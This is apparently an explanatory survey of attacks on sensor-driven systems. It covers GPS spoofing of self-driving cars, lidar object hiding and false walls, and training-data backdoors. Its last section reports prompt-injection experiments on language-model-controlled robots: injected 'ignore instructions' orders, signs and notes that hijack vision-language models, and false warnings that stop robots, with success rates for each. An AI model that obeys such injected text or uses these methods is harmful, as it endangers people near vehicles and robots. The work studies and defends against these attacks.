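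Almost all linear systems reach this maximum, in the sense that if *A* and *C* were filled with random numbers, the probability of an exception would be zero. But engineers do not choose these numbers at random, and the systems they design can be exceptions. Suppose a store has two separate rooms at constant temperatures, with three thermometers in one and two in the other. The general limit for five sensors is two false readings, but this system cannot correct even one if it occurs in the second room, because the two thermometers there would disagree and there would be no way to tell which was right.

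It is hard to calculate how many false sensors a given system can tolerate. The obvious method may have to check every subset of the sensors, about a trillion subsets for 40 sensors, and a much faster general method is unlikely to exist. Recovering the state is also slow if the software searches for the smallest set of false sensors that could explain the data. Fawzi and colleagues offer a faster estimator that instead minimises the total size of the assumed changes to the readings, but it may tolerate fewer false sensors. They also show that if a local controller has secure access to the state, engineers can usually choose its settings so that a remote monitoring system tolerates the maximum possible number of false sensors.

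*Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (Showkatbakhsh, Shoukry and colleagues, 2019) extended the condition to attackers who also falsify the commands sent to valves, motors and other actuators. The limit of half applies to the sensors of every linear system, but actuators have no such general limit. In some systems, the software can recover the state even if every actuator is under attack.

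### Recovering the state when most sensors are false

Wei Liu's method in *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) nevertheless recovers the exact state with more than half of the sensors under attack. (Wei Liu was not involved in the power-grid paper.) In simulations, the attacker controlled four and then five of the six sensors in one system, and four of the seven in a model of three rotating masses joined by shafts.

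When four of the six sensors were false, the first method calculated the system's state from each sensor alone, using four successive readings. The two correct sensors gave the same answer and the four false ones gave four different answers, so the method chose the answer that appeared twice. With five false sensors, the correct answer appeared only once, so this method could not identify it. A second method checked whether each sensor's answers for successive moments followed the system's equations, and only the correct sensor's did.

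These results are consistent with the limit that Fawzi and colleagues found, because their condition guarantees recovery whatever the attacker does, while Liu's results depend on several extra conditions. The software must know the maximum number of false sensors, and the attacker cannot switch to different ones. The model must be exact and the correct readings free of noise. The sensors that remain after the suspects are discarded must still determine the whole state, which in the six-sensor example means that every sensor must be able to do so alone. The false data also must not agree on one wrong state or follow the system's equations. In the simulations they did neither, because the attacker added large, nearly constant values and sine waves that were not designed to fit together.

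An attacker who knows *A* and *C* could make the false readings fit together by simulating the system from a different starting state and having each compromised sensor report what it would then read. Four of the six sensors would agree on the wrong state and only two on the right one. Liu considers this very hard, because the attacker must know the system exactly, solve the necessary equations and control the right sensors at the right times. But it requires much the same knowledge as the power-grid attack, so an operator should not rely on attackers lacking that knowledge.

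Part of the disagreement is about what "correctable" means. Liu calls a state correctable if it appears in a list of candidates, even if the software cannot tell which candidate is right. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between narrowing the state down to a list and identifying it. Suppose that at most *s* sensors are false. If the remaining readings still determine the state after any *s* sensors are removed, the software can narrow the state down to a finite list. If they still determine it after any 2*s* sensors are removed, the list contains only the true state.

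A list of possible states can still be useful. Tan and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the whole system and its defences, and they choose control actions that are safe for every state on the list. For example, if four thermometers read 3, 3, 6 and 6 °C, running the compressor briefly might be safe at either temperature. When the possible states are far apart, there may be no action that is safe for all of them.

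### Assumptions that real systems break

The results on state estimation assume that the matrices describe the real system. A grid's *H* changes when a line fails, and a cold store's *A* changes when someone props the door open. If the operator's model is out of date, correct readings produce large residuals and false alarms. Raising the threshold stops the alarms but lets an attacker make larger changes to readings without being detected. In the three-meter example, a threshold of 3 instead of 1 would let the attacker change the second reading from 20 to 25 without altering the third.

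Many real systems are also nonlinear. Liu and colleagues warn that their linear model of power flow becomes inaccurate for large grids, which may limit the effect of an attack based on it. If the readings depend on the state through a nonlinear function *h*, the attacker can add *h*(*x̂* + *c*) − *h*(*x̂*) instead of *Hc*. The false state *x̂* + *c* then fits the false readings as well as *x̂* fitted the original ones. But the attacker now has to know the current estimate as well as the layout of the grid, so nonlinearity makes the attack harder without preventing it. The limit of half still holds, because the argument with two groups of sensors does not assume linearity. Cameras and learned models usually have no simple equation to analyze, so the evidence has to come from experiments.

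The assumption most likely to fail is that only a limited number of devices are compromised. Wagner assumes that each sensor has its own secure channel and that the central computer is trustworthy. Marzullo assumes that sensors fail independently, but a common cause can make several fail together. Elmenreich (2008) gives the example of infrared distance sensors of the same type, which can all give false readings at once because of surrounding light.

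Some recent work requires certain sensors to be secure instead of limiting how many can be false. Tian, Li and Zhong (2026), in *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems*, allow several of the other sensors to be false at the same time. Their method adds small disturbances to the control commands, chosen to separate the readings consistent with the secure sensors from those an attack would produce. They tested it in simulations of a drone with attacks on its satellite positioning and its lidar, which measures distances with a laser. The method still needs a known limit on the noise, and the operator has to know which sensors are secure.

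An operator applying any of these limits should count the separate routes by which an attacker could reach the readings, not just the sensors. The cold store's thermometers all report through one gateway, so adding more would not help against an attacker who controls the gateway.

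## Does combining several sensors protect the decision?

Combining readings from several sensors, called sensor fusion, defeats many attacks, but it can fail when an attacker deceives the sensor the software relies on most. A self-driving car estimates its position using a GPS receiver, motion sensors and lidar (laser ranging). An attacker who deceives only the GPS receiver usually achieves little, because the lidar readings correct the estimate. However, sensor fusion rarely weights all sensors equally, and the weights change from moment to moment.

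### How a Kalman filter weights its sensors

The Kalman filter is the most common method of fusing position readings. It keeps an estimate of the position and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is, and it repeats two steps. In the prediction step, it uses the motion sensors to calculate where the car should be now, and the uncertainty grows a little. In the update step, it takes a position reading from GPS or lidar and moves the estimate part of the way towards it. For a single quantity, such as the car's sideways distance from the centre of its lane, the update is

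*K* = *P* ÷ (*P* + *R*)

*x̂* = *x* + *K*(*z* − *x*)

*P̂* = (1 − *K*)*P*

Here *x* is the predicted position and *P* is its variance, the square of its typical error. The sensor reading is *z*, and *R* is its stated variance. The weight *K* lies between 0 and 1 and is large when the prediction is uncertain and the sensor's stated variance is small.

Most filters also reject implausible readings. A common test squares the difference between a reading and the filter's prediction, divides by the sum of their variances, and discards the reading if the result exceeds 3.841. Ordinary noise causes this only about 5% of the time. The drone autopilot PX4 applies a similar test and treats a long run of rejected readings as a sign of spoofing or a faulty sensor, according to *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (2025).

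Suppose a car is in the centre of its lane, at 0 metres, and a false GPS signal places it 0.4 metres to the right. The GPS reading has a stated typical error of 0.2 metres, so *R* is 0.04. The lidar then gives a correct reading of 0 metres. The table shows what happens when the filter's estimate and the lidar reading both have low uncertainty, and when both have high uncertainty.

| | Confident | Uncertain |
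|---|---|---|
| Typical error of the prediction | 0.1 m | 0.4 m |
| Weight of the GPS reading | 0.01 ÷ 0.05 = 0.2 | 0.16 ÷ 0.20 = 0.8 |
| Estimate after the GPS reading | 0.08 m | 0.32 m |
| Typical error of the lidar | 0.1 m | 0.8 m |
| Weight of the lidar reading | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Estimate after the lidar reading | 0.04 m | 0.30 m |

The same false signal leaves an error about seven times larger when the filter's estimate is uncertain. The test also accepts larger GPS errors in that case, up to 0.88 metres instead of 0.44.

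The reading *z* does not appear in the formulas for *K* and *P̂*. The filter's calculated error therefore shrinks after every reading it accepts, even a false one, and the filter may later reject correct readings. Suppose a series of false GPS positions has moved the estimate to 1 metre and reduced its calculated typical error to 0.15 metres. A lidar reading of 0 metres with a typical error of 0.1 metres now scores 1 ÷ 0.0325 ≈ 31 on the test, and the filter rejects it. The filter's weighting would give the most precise estimate possible if all errors were random and the stated variances were correct. However, an attacker's errors are not random, and the stated variance of a spoofed reading is based on signal quality, which does not show whether the reading is true.

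### Misleading a car about its position

In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) built an attack that exploits this weakness. Their main target was the positioning software of Apollo, the self-driving system of the Chinese company Baidu, which normally located a car to within about 5 cm. They first searched for the false GPS positions that would push its estimate furthest off within ten seconds. In an artificial drive without sensor noise, the error never exceeded 8 cm. In a four-minute recording of a real drive, the error stayed below 0.895 metres, the amount needed to take a car off a local road, in 76% of the ten-second periods.

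But in 14% of the periods, the error exceeded 2 metres. It grew exponentially in all of these, and by the later readings the filter was rejecting the lidar as an outlier. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect. They found it most strongly associated with an uncertain estimate at the start and an uncertain lidar position during the attack, as in the right-hand column of the table.

An attacker driving behind the car cannot see these uncertainties, so in the attack, called FusionRipper, the attacker finds the weak moments by trial. The attacker first transmits GPS positions with a constant sideways offset and watches the car. The car steers to keep its estimated position in the centre of the lane, so if the estimate shifts right, the real car moves left. When the car is about to touch a lane line, the attacker starts multiplying the offset by a fixed factor at every GPS reading,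 once a second. With an offset of 0.6 metres and a factor of 1.6, the false position is more than 6 metres off after five multiplications.

Shen and colleagues tested the attack on six recordings of real drives. Given two minutes per attempt, it pushed the estimate far enough to take the car off the road in at least 97% of attempts in every recording, and into the opposite lane in at least 91.3%. These figures use the best offset and factor for each recording, which an attacker would not know in advance. When the researchers chose the settings using other recordings, success rates averaged 84.2% and 80.7%. Neither stage of the attack succeeded in more than about 14% of attempts on its own.

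The researchers did not spoof a real car because of the cost and legal restrictions. In a simulator, the complete Apollo system hit a road barrier in one demonstration and a stop sign in another. Apollo's cameras did not prevent these crashes because its perception software detected obstacles but left locating the car on the road entirely to the positioning software. *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, a later paper by Shen, Luo and colleagues, used camera-based lane detection to detect and correct the drift.

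Shen (2021) reported that the team had notified 29 companies working on self-driving cars, of which 17 had begun investigating and one was already working on a fix. In *The Ghost Navigator*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) note that Apollo still used the same family of positioning software up to version 10.0, and they made the attack more effective by timing it to the car's movement. According to the paper's project page, the software gives GPS less weight while a car is stationary or braking and more weight as its speed rises. The attacker can wait for the car to pull away from a standstill, or stop suddenly in front of it so that it has to stop and start again.

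This timing raised the success rate from FusionRipper's 59.5% to 82% for sending the vehicle off the road, and from FusionRipper's 45.5% to 73.5% for sending it into the opposite lane. FusionRipper did far worse here than in its original tests, so its success evidently depends a good deal on the drive and the settings. Zhang and colleagues also report testing their attack on real self-driving vehicles. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) concludes from both attacks that checking whether the numbers inside a fusion system agree may not be enough.

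Sensors other than GPS can also dominate the fused result. Xiao and colleagues describe an experiment by Nashimoto and colleagues on software that estimates a device's tilt from a gyroscope, an accelerometer and a magnetometer. Deceiving the dominant sensor alone changed the estimate.

### Hiding objects from lidar

A car must also detect what is around it, and a learned model usually combines the sensor data for this task. Lidar sends out laser pulses and calculates distances from the time the echoes take to return, producing a set of 3D points called a point cloud. Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2023), in *You Can't See Me*, found a way to delete the points belonging to a real pedestrian or car.

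Their attack exploits two ordinary features of lidar systems. When several echoes return from one pulse, the sensor normally keeps the strongest. The sensor or the driving software then discards points closer than a minimum distance, often 40 or 90 cm, because these usually come from rain or the car's own roof. The attacker fires laser pulses timed to look like strong echoes from within that distance. The sensor keeps these false echoes instead of the pedestrian's, and the minimum-distance filter then discards the false echoes.

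Cao and colleagues tested the deletion of lidar points on a real sensor, but most of its consequences on a computer. In a laboratory, they could delete every point in a 45-degree sector. Outdoors, they removed pedestrians from the point cloud with the attacking laser up to 10 metres from the sensor. When the lidar was on a vehicle moving at 5 km/h, they removed 90% of an obstacle's points with a success rate of 92.7%. To measure the effect on perception, they simulated attacks in recorded street scenes. Detection of the targeted obstacles fell by 43% to 76% in three models that fuse camera images with lidar. The collisions with a pedestrian and a stopped vehicle took place in a simulator, under ideal conditions for the attacker.

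The camera images still showed the obstacles, but that was often not enough. A camera image does not directly give distances, so fusion models tend to rely on lidar to place an object in space. Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found the same dependence in *What Would Trojans Do?*, where the attacker instead alters a sensor's data from inside its software. In their simulations and tests on recorded data, attacks on the camera alone had little effect on safety, while attacks on the lidar could cause emergency braking or collisions. When they tracked objects separately with each sensor before combining the tracks, dangerous outcomes fell below 5% across all their attacks.

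Adding a second lidar helps more directly. *Effects of Redundant LiDAR Sensors on Object Hiding Attacks* (Lee, Flinchbaugh and colleagues, 2025) simulated a car with one, two and three lidars whose fields of view overlapped. The driving software pools the points from all the lidars before looking for objects, so points from an undisturbed lidar partly fill the gap the attack leaves. At full strength, Cao and colleagues' attack hid vehicles about 65% less often with two lidars than with one, and about 83% less often with three. If the attack hid 90 of 100 vehicles from a single lidar, it would hide about 15 from three.

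The results for pedestrians were similar but less reliable, because the model detected simulated pedestrians poorly even without an attack. All of these tests were simulations, and the attacks targeted only one lidar. An attacker with a second laser might do much better, though aiming and timing two lasers at a moving car would be harder.

### A false wall that moves

Lidar can also serve as a positioning sensor. The software compares each scan with the previous one and calculates how the vehicle must have moved for the walls, corners and posts to line up. This method was thought hard to attack in streets and rooms with many such features, because the real points far outweigh a few false ones. In *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), Nagata, Koide and colleagues overcame this difficulty by designing the false points based on how the matching process works.

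The attacker places a laser beside the route and creates a false wall or corner across 80 degrees of the lidar's view. Earlier attacks used a curved wall, whose errors pointed in different directions and partly cancelled out. A flat wall or a right-angled corner concentrates the errors in a few directions. The attacker also moves the false wall towards or away from the vehicle between scans. If the wall moves too far, the software finds no match and ignores it, so the attacker keeps each step just within the matching limit. In the simulations, the wall moved 49 metres in 5 seconds, about 1 metre per scan for a lidar that makes ten scans a second.

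Nagata and colleagues tested the attack in the real world and in simulations based on recorded drives, where they placed the laser at 100 points along each of three routes. The attack disrupted positioning more often than earlier attacks did. In one real-world test in feature-rich surroundings, it misled a program called FAST-LIO2, while the earlier attacks had no effect.

FAST-LIO2 already fuses lidar with motion sensors, but the researchers' defence uses the same motion sensors separately to detect the attack. It calculates the vehicle's direction and speed from the motion sensors alone and compares them with the movement calculated from lidar. When the two differ too much, it discards the lidar position and navigates by the motion sensors until the attack ends. The detector was more than 90% accurate. It probably works because the false lidar points cannot affect the separate calculation,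 whereas in a fused estimate they also affect how the software interprets the motion data. The motion sensors can replace lidar only for a limited time because their errors accumulate.

### Why some combinations protect and others do not

| Experiment | False sensor | Correct sensors | Type of test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues, 2020 | GPS | Lidar, motion sensors | Recorded drives and simulation | Off the road in at least 97% of attempts with the best settings |
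| Cao and colleagues | Lidar | Camera | Physical deletion of points; fusion tested on altered recordings | Detection down 43% to 76% |
| Lee and colleagues | One lidar | One or two more lidars | Simulation | Success in hiding vehicles down by up to 83% |
| Nagata and colleagues | Lidar | Motion sensors | Simulation and physical | Positioning misled; separate comparison over 90% accurate at detecting it |

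The percentages measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the attacks. It is more useful to compare what the sensors that were still correct could contribute. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the extra lidars supplied the data the attacker had removed, in a form the detector could use at once. In Cao and colleagues' tests, the camera supplied evidence of a pedestrian but not the distances the models needed. In the GPS attacks, the lidar supplied the right position, but the filter gave it little weight or rejected it. A buyer who only counted sensors would see redundancy in all these systems and miss these differences.

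Combining different kinds of sensors usually makes an attack harder. Xiao and colleagues note that even motion sensors of different types tend to have different resonant frequencies, so one sound rarely disturbs them all. But an attacker may find a single object that deceives several sensors. In *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security*, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) describe objects wrapped in metal foil that interfered with camera, lidar and radar together. They also combined false infrared and lidar signals in a digital simulation, producing a phantom object that appeared in both sensors' data.

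There is less evidence for sensor fusion as a defense than its reputation suggests. Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies of attacks on self-driving perception. Only six attacked the fusion stage, and most tests used simulations or recorded data. Researchers who demonstrate an attack on one sensor often recommend fusion as the remedy without testing it.

### When a system absorbs a false reading and when it amplifies one

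A false estimate causes harm only through the actions it leads to. Closed-loop control reduces some errors and amplifies others. For example, sound can make a gyroscope register vibrations that aren't there. According to Xiao and colleagues, flight controllers are immune to most of these false vibrations above about 5 Hz, because the aircraft cannot respond that fast and errors in opposite directions cancel.

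The arithmetic shows how much the timing matters. To get the heading, the software adds up the turning rates that the gyroscope reports. Suppose a false reading swings between +10 and −10 degrees per second, five times a second. The resulting heading error swings by only

10 ÷ (2π × 5) ≈ 0.3 degrees

to either side. A constant false reading of 0.5 degrees per second is twenty times weaker, but after a minute it produces a heading error of 30 degrees. The effect on position grows faster still. A drone flying at 10 metres per second with that constant error would be about 4 metres off course after 10 seconds and 17 metres after 20, if nothing else corrected its heading.

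The loop can also turn a falsely reported movement into a real one. A camera stabiliser that receives a false report of a left tilt tilts the camera to the right. If the reported tilt alternates between left and right slowly enough for the motors to follow, the stabiliser shakes the camera. FusionRipper uses the same mechanism, making the car steer to correct an error that exists only in its position estimate.

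Closed loops have a compensating advantage because software can predict roughly what a sensor should report after each action. If a car brakes and its speed reading rises, something is wrong. Comparing readings with predictions helps most when an attacker wants a sudden change, and least when the false readings follow the expected response.

Learned perception has similar strengths and weaknesses. A model that recognises objects or speech can often work despite random noise, because the features it uses survive. It may also reject crude imitations. For example, Xiao and colleagues note that spoken commands replayed by ultrasound do not easily pass a check of the speaker's identity. An attacker who only disturbs a sensor therefore has little control over the model's output.

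That changes when the attacker searches for the disturbances that affect the model most. With access to the model's internal numbers, the attacker can calculate which small change to the input would most alter the output. Without access, the attacker can try many signals and keep those that work best. Xiao and colleagues describe a case in which researchers found that object detectors mistook very small clusters of lidar points for real objects, then used a laser to create such clusters and make the model detect a false obstacle. Passing a test with random noise is therefore little evidence that a system can withstand signals chosen to make it fail.

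### Steering a chain of learned components

A self-driving car uses different models at different times. It may use a lane detector on the motorway and a kerb detector while parking, and the output of one model can determine which others it uses next. *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (Choi, Alfeld and Ma, 2026) describes how an attacker could exploit this sequence.

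Their framework represents the system as a set of states with permitted moves between them. In their illustrative car, the states are stopped, accelerating, lane keeping, decelerating, passing and parking. The attacker wants the car to reach a chosen state, such as stopped, as soon as possible. In each state *s*, the attacker tries to deceive the models into choosing an action *a*†, and succeeds with probability α. If the attempt fails, the car chooses among its normal actions with probabilities *P*(*a*|*s*). The chance of moving to a state *s*′ is therefore

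α × [1 if *a*† leads to *s*′, otherwise 0] + (1 − α) × [the chance that the car would normally move to *s*′]

These probabilities define a Markov decision process, a standard model for choosing actions when their results are uncertain. The attacker earns a reward for reaching the target, and a later reward counts for less. Solving the process gives an attack policy, which specifies the best deception to attempt in each state.

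The best policy may start with a deception that looks like a poor choice. Take a car in the lane-keeping state, and suppose the attacker can make it decelerate with probability 0.5 or start parking with probability 0.3. From decelerating, the chance of then forcing a stop is 0.2, and from parking it is 0.9. Considering only two successful deceptions in a row, the chances are

0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 by way of decelerating

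0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 by way of parking

The attacker should start with the harder deception. (These probabilities are invented for the arithmetic, and the full calculation also includes failed attempts and the car's normal behavior.) A weakness in a model used only for parking can thus affect what the car does on the motorway. An engineer who tested each model separately would find each weakness but not how an attacker could exploit them in sequence.

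Choi and colleagues also show how the car's ordinary settings change what an attack requires. If the car brakes readily for hazards, a small false obstacle may be enough to make it begin stopping. If it prefers to overtake, it will drive around that obstacle, and the attacker needs something more elaborate, such as a false blockage across several lanes.

The framework is a work in progress with an illustrative example, and it has not been tested on a deployed system. It assumes that the attacker knows every state, the car's usual choices and each deception's chance of success. In this first version, a deception either produces the intended action or has no effect, whereas a real one might produce a third action that nobody intended. The calculation could still help defenders, because an engineer who knows the system can estimate these probabilities more easily than an attacker can. Choi and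 colleagues leave open how to redesign the sequence of states to resist such attacks.

### When false readings become training data

False readings can also affect decisions long after they stop, if a system uses its stored readings to retrain a model. Suppose the cold store's software learns from its log how quickly the compressor cools the air, and retrains each month on the last 30 days. The true rate is 1 °C per hour. For ten of those days, an attacker replaces the readings so that the temperature seems to fall by 2 °C per hour whenever the compressor runs. If every day contributes equally, the model learns a rate of

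(20 × 1 + 10 × 2) ÷ 30 ≈ 1.33 °C per hour

The attacker then stops, and all later readings are correct. When a warm delivery raises the store to 7 °C, the software plans to cool it by 4 degrees but schedules three hours of cooling instead of four, so the store ends up at 4 °C instead of 3 °C. A closed-loop controller would detect the remaining degree and keep cooling, but a system that planned the whole night's cooling in advance would stop after three hours.

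How long the error lasts depends on which readings the operator keeps for training. If the software trains on a 30-day window, the false readings drop out once they are more than 30 days old. If it trains on its entire history, the error shrinks as correct data accumulate but never disappears. To repair the existing model, the operator has to retrain it without the false readings.

Plachinda and Reyes (2022), of the US Idaho National Laboratory, describe a case with higher stakes in *Exploiting Internet of Things (IoT) Data Streams*. The International Atomic Energy Agency receives large amounts of sensor data from nuclear sites, and learned models can help sort it. A state might hide the diversion of nuclear material by secretly altering the data in transit, so that the models' predictions no longer matched what the plant was doing. The paper proposes a testbed for studying this threat but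 gives no results.

In a lane-detection experiment included in a review by Khan and colleagues, Han and colleagues contaminated a model's training data so that traffic cones on the road would trigger it to misread the lane markings. They tested the attack on recorded road images and in real-world conditions. This kind of trigger is called a backdoor, and it is difficult to find because the model can behave normally whenever the trigger is absent. Xiao and colleagues report that researchers have also used distortions produced by sensor attacks, rather than visible objects, as triggers.

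The lane-detection attacker altered the training data directly, so the experiment does not show that someone could plant a backdoor just by deceiving cars on the road. A vehicle maker that retrains on recordings from its fleet would normally select the recordings and add labels, such as the correct position of each lane line. Either step could remove false data or let it through. The cold store is more exposed to this kind of attack because its software uses the later temperature reading as the correct answer for the earlier one, so an attacker who controls the thermometer supplies both the input and the label.

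## What changes when a language model reads the sensors?

A language model receives its instructions and sensor readings in the same input. Anyone who can alter a sensor feed can give the model a false measurement, and may also be able to insert instructions that the model follows. The fixed rule in the cold store cannot follow inserted instructions, because it only compares a number with 5 °C.

### How readings become part of the model's input

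The input usually begins with the operator's standing instructions, called the system prompt, followed by the user's request and the data. In the cold store, ordinary code might write each reading as a line such as "rack 2: 6.0 °C at 14:05". A speech recogniser turns sound into a transcript. Text that a camera sees can enter in two ways. Character-recognition software can copy out the letters, or a vision-language model, which accepts pictures as well as text, can take in the whole image. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, write such a model as

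*y* = *f*ₗ(*f*ᵥ(*I*), *f*ₜ(*p*))

Here *f*ᵥ converts the image *I* and *f*ₜ converts the written prompt *p* into the same numerical form, and the language model *f*ₗ produces the output *y* from both. A word on a sign in the image therefore reaches the same part of the model as a word from the operator.

The conversion also discards information. Dorzhiev (2026), in *RIPA*, describes a robot whose lidar measures 360 distances per scan. A program groups them into eight directions, keeps the shortest distance in each, and describes in words which directions are clear. The model never receives the other 352 distances. Similarly, a transcript gives the words but not whether a colleague or a hidden loudspeaker produced them.

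When a language model controls a robot, the result of each action goes back to the model as new input, forming a closed loop (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026, *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics*). Several robots may also share one input. In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) added hostile text to the observations of one simulated household robot. The text also affected the other robots because a single call to the model chose the actions for all of them. Giving each robot its own call reduced this effect but did not eliminate it.

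### False facts and injected instructions

Suppose an attacker wants the cold store's agent to leave the compressors off. The attacker could give the agent a false fact by making a thermometer report 3 °C when the air is at 6 °C. Or the attacker could rename the thermometer so that its name contains an instruction to leave the compressors off. This second attack is prompt injection, which means placing text in a model's input so that the model treats it as an instruction.

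Many defences against prompt injection try to separate instructions from data, for example by labelling the data and training the model not to follow instructions inside it. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes a version that ranks the system prompt as most trusted, then the user, then data from tools. If the separation worked perfectly, the model would treat the thermometer's new name only as data.

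The false 3 °C would still keep the compressors off, because the agent's job is to act on the temperature. The same paper explains that if a model acts on data, the data must influence its output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) adds that false data can enter the values an agent passes to its tools, even when the agent follows no outside instruction. For example, the agent might rightly decide to schedule cooling but calculate the wrong number of hours.

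A filter that searches for hidden commands won't catch a false temperature, because the reading contains no command. Schlichtkrull (2025) makes the same argument about misleading web documents in *Attacks by Content*, and tested 19 models on 60 invented cases. Without protection, the models passed the misleading content on to the user in 62% to 98% of cases. When they also received a fact-check and a warning about the source, the range fell to 0% to 32%. In a cold store, the closest equivalent would be a second thermometer and a record of the first one's past faults.

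The line between fact and instruction is less clear in words than in numbers. A notice that a machine is out of order only states a fact, but a model that treats it as true will change its plan much as if someone had told it to.

### Fabricated lidar data and the RIPA experiments

Dorzhiev tested both kinds of attack on a simulated wheeled robot running ROS 2, a common framework in which a robot's programs exchange messages. In the tests of injected instructions, a language model read a text and chose which of two zones the robot would drive to. Each attack text named the correct zone but also contained an order to go to the other one. Dorzhiev tried three forms of the order on five models, with 100 runs of each. The table shows how often the robot went to the wrong zone.

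| Model | Plain order to ignore earlier instructions | Order laid out like a system message | Order between markers used in chat formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99% | 93% | 61% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Two models never followed the plain order but followed the other two forms every time. Their training may have taught them to distrust certain phrases rather than to separate data from instructions.

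The orders also survived conversion from images and sound to text. Character-recognition software recovered the text from all five test images, one of them blurred. Dorzhiev also had a speech recogniser transcribe computer-generated speech and gave each transcript to DeepSeek-V4-Flash 30 times. With one transcript, which had a word error rate of 92%, the robot still went to the wrong zone in 29 of 30 runs, and the other run timed out.

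The lidar test used only false distances, with no orders. A single false obstacle ahead made the robot turn left, and false obstacles on every side made it stop. It also stopped when the path ahead was clear but the other seven directions appeared blocked. Each of the three attacks succeeded in all 30 runs on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the only model that received false lidar data.

In this test, a program published fabricated scans on the robot's internal message network, and the robot's own software turned them into text in the model's context. The test did not involve spoofing a physical lidar, which researchers have done with lasers. As Dorzhiev acknowledges, an attacker with access to the message network could usually send commands straight to the motors. But false scans are harder to notice than direct commands, because the robot appears in the logs to be responding sensibly to obstacles.

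A fixed rule would also turn away from an obstacle reported 30 cm ahead, so the 100% success rate is not very surprising. The result does show that the model added no check, although the design apparently gave it no second sensor to compare the reading with.

Dorzhiev also built a filter for the camera and audio text. Its rules check for suspicious words and layouts and block any message that names both zones. Other doubtful messages go to a second language model, which checks whether they are malicious. The filter stopped every known attack, but 58 of 570 trials with disguised orders (10.2%) got through. All 58 came from two of the 19 disguises, one using synonyms and the other spelling words out with hyphens. The rules had passed both as clean, so the second model never checked them.

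The filter blocked none of 20 harmless commands, but each named only one zone. A legitimate order to carry a box from one zone to the other would break the rule against naming both. The filter also doesn't inspect the lidar description, and a search for suspicious wording would find nothing there.

### Signs in front of a camera

Burbano and colleagues designed signs to make a vision-language model give a dangerous answer. Their method searches for effective wording, then adjusts features such as colour. They tested it on three tasks: choosing a safe roof for a drone's emergency landing, picking out a police car from the air, and deciding what a self-driving car should do next. For these tasks, they digitally added signs to images they had not used in the search. They also printed signs and photographed them with a small robot vehicle's camera. Another vehicle blocked the robot's path, so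 the right answer was to stop.

The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL2.5 8B, no sign | InternVL2.5 8B, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing roof, digital | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Police car, digital | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Driving decision, digital | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Printed sign on the vehicle ahead | 4% | 88% | 17% | 54% |
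| Printed sign beside the route | 4% | 93% | 17% | 42% |

InternVL often gave the wrong answer without any sign, so the signs added much less to its errors than to GPT-4o's. The physical tests scored the commands that the models gave for photographs, so these percentages are not collision rates. In a separate flight simulation, a drone that always chose the clear roof without a sign landed on the debris-covered one in 92% of runs with it. (The paper's introduction and The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* give 95.5% for the police-car task, but the results tables give 91% to 92%.)

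GPT-4o's explanations show that it had detected the danger. In one case, it identified a possible collision but treated the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe. The sign served partly as an instruction and partly as false information.

An attacker needs some preparation to reach these rates. Burbano and colleagues assume the attacker can query the same model beforehand and knows its system prompt. On the images used in the search, the best wording in plain colours fooled GPT-4o in 25.5% of roof choices. Optimising the colours as well raised this to 73%.

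Ordinary printed notes work less often but are still a risk. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) placed 20 different notes on a real robot's table, one at a time, and asked three models to plan how to sort fruit into baskets, though the robot did not carry out the plans. The notes succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. Notes that resembled ordinary labels never worked, while those that claimed official authority worked in 57% to 80% of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini. Stating the sorting rule in the robot's command made GPT-4o and Gemini more vulnerable overall, because a note could then replace the rule.

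Telling the models to ignore text in the scene cut the attacks' success rate to 0.3% for Gemini and zero for Qwen, but only to 6.7% for GPT-4o. Under one of the three commands, a false notice that the correct basket was disabled still misled GPT-4o every time. Covering all text in the image stopped every attack, but it would also prevent a robot from reading shelf numbers or medicine labels.

### Short warnings that stop a robot

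An attacker who only wants to stop a robot can use the kind of warning it should obey. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) inserted short safety phrases that told a simulated home robot to stop or reported a hazard. They wrote the phrases directly into the robot's audio transcript and played no sound. The table shows how often the robot stopped with the six most effective phrases.

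| Model | One phrase | Same phrase three times | Three different phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 74% | 80% | 98% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 65% | 59% | 96% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 38% | 29% | 79% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 70% | 43% | 90% |

Steinberg and Gal suggest that the models treat different warnings as independent evidence of one emergency. All three warnings here came through one audio channel, so a single attacker could supply them all. Treating them as independent would be reasonable if they came from separate sensors. This is another common-cause problem, but in this case no engineer decided how many warnings should count as proof.

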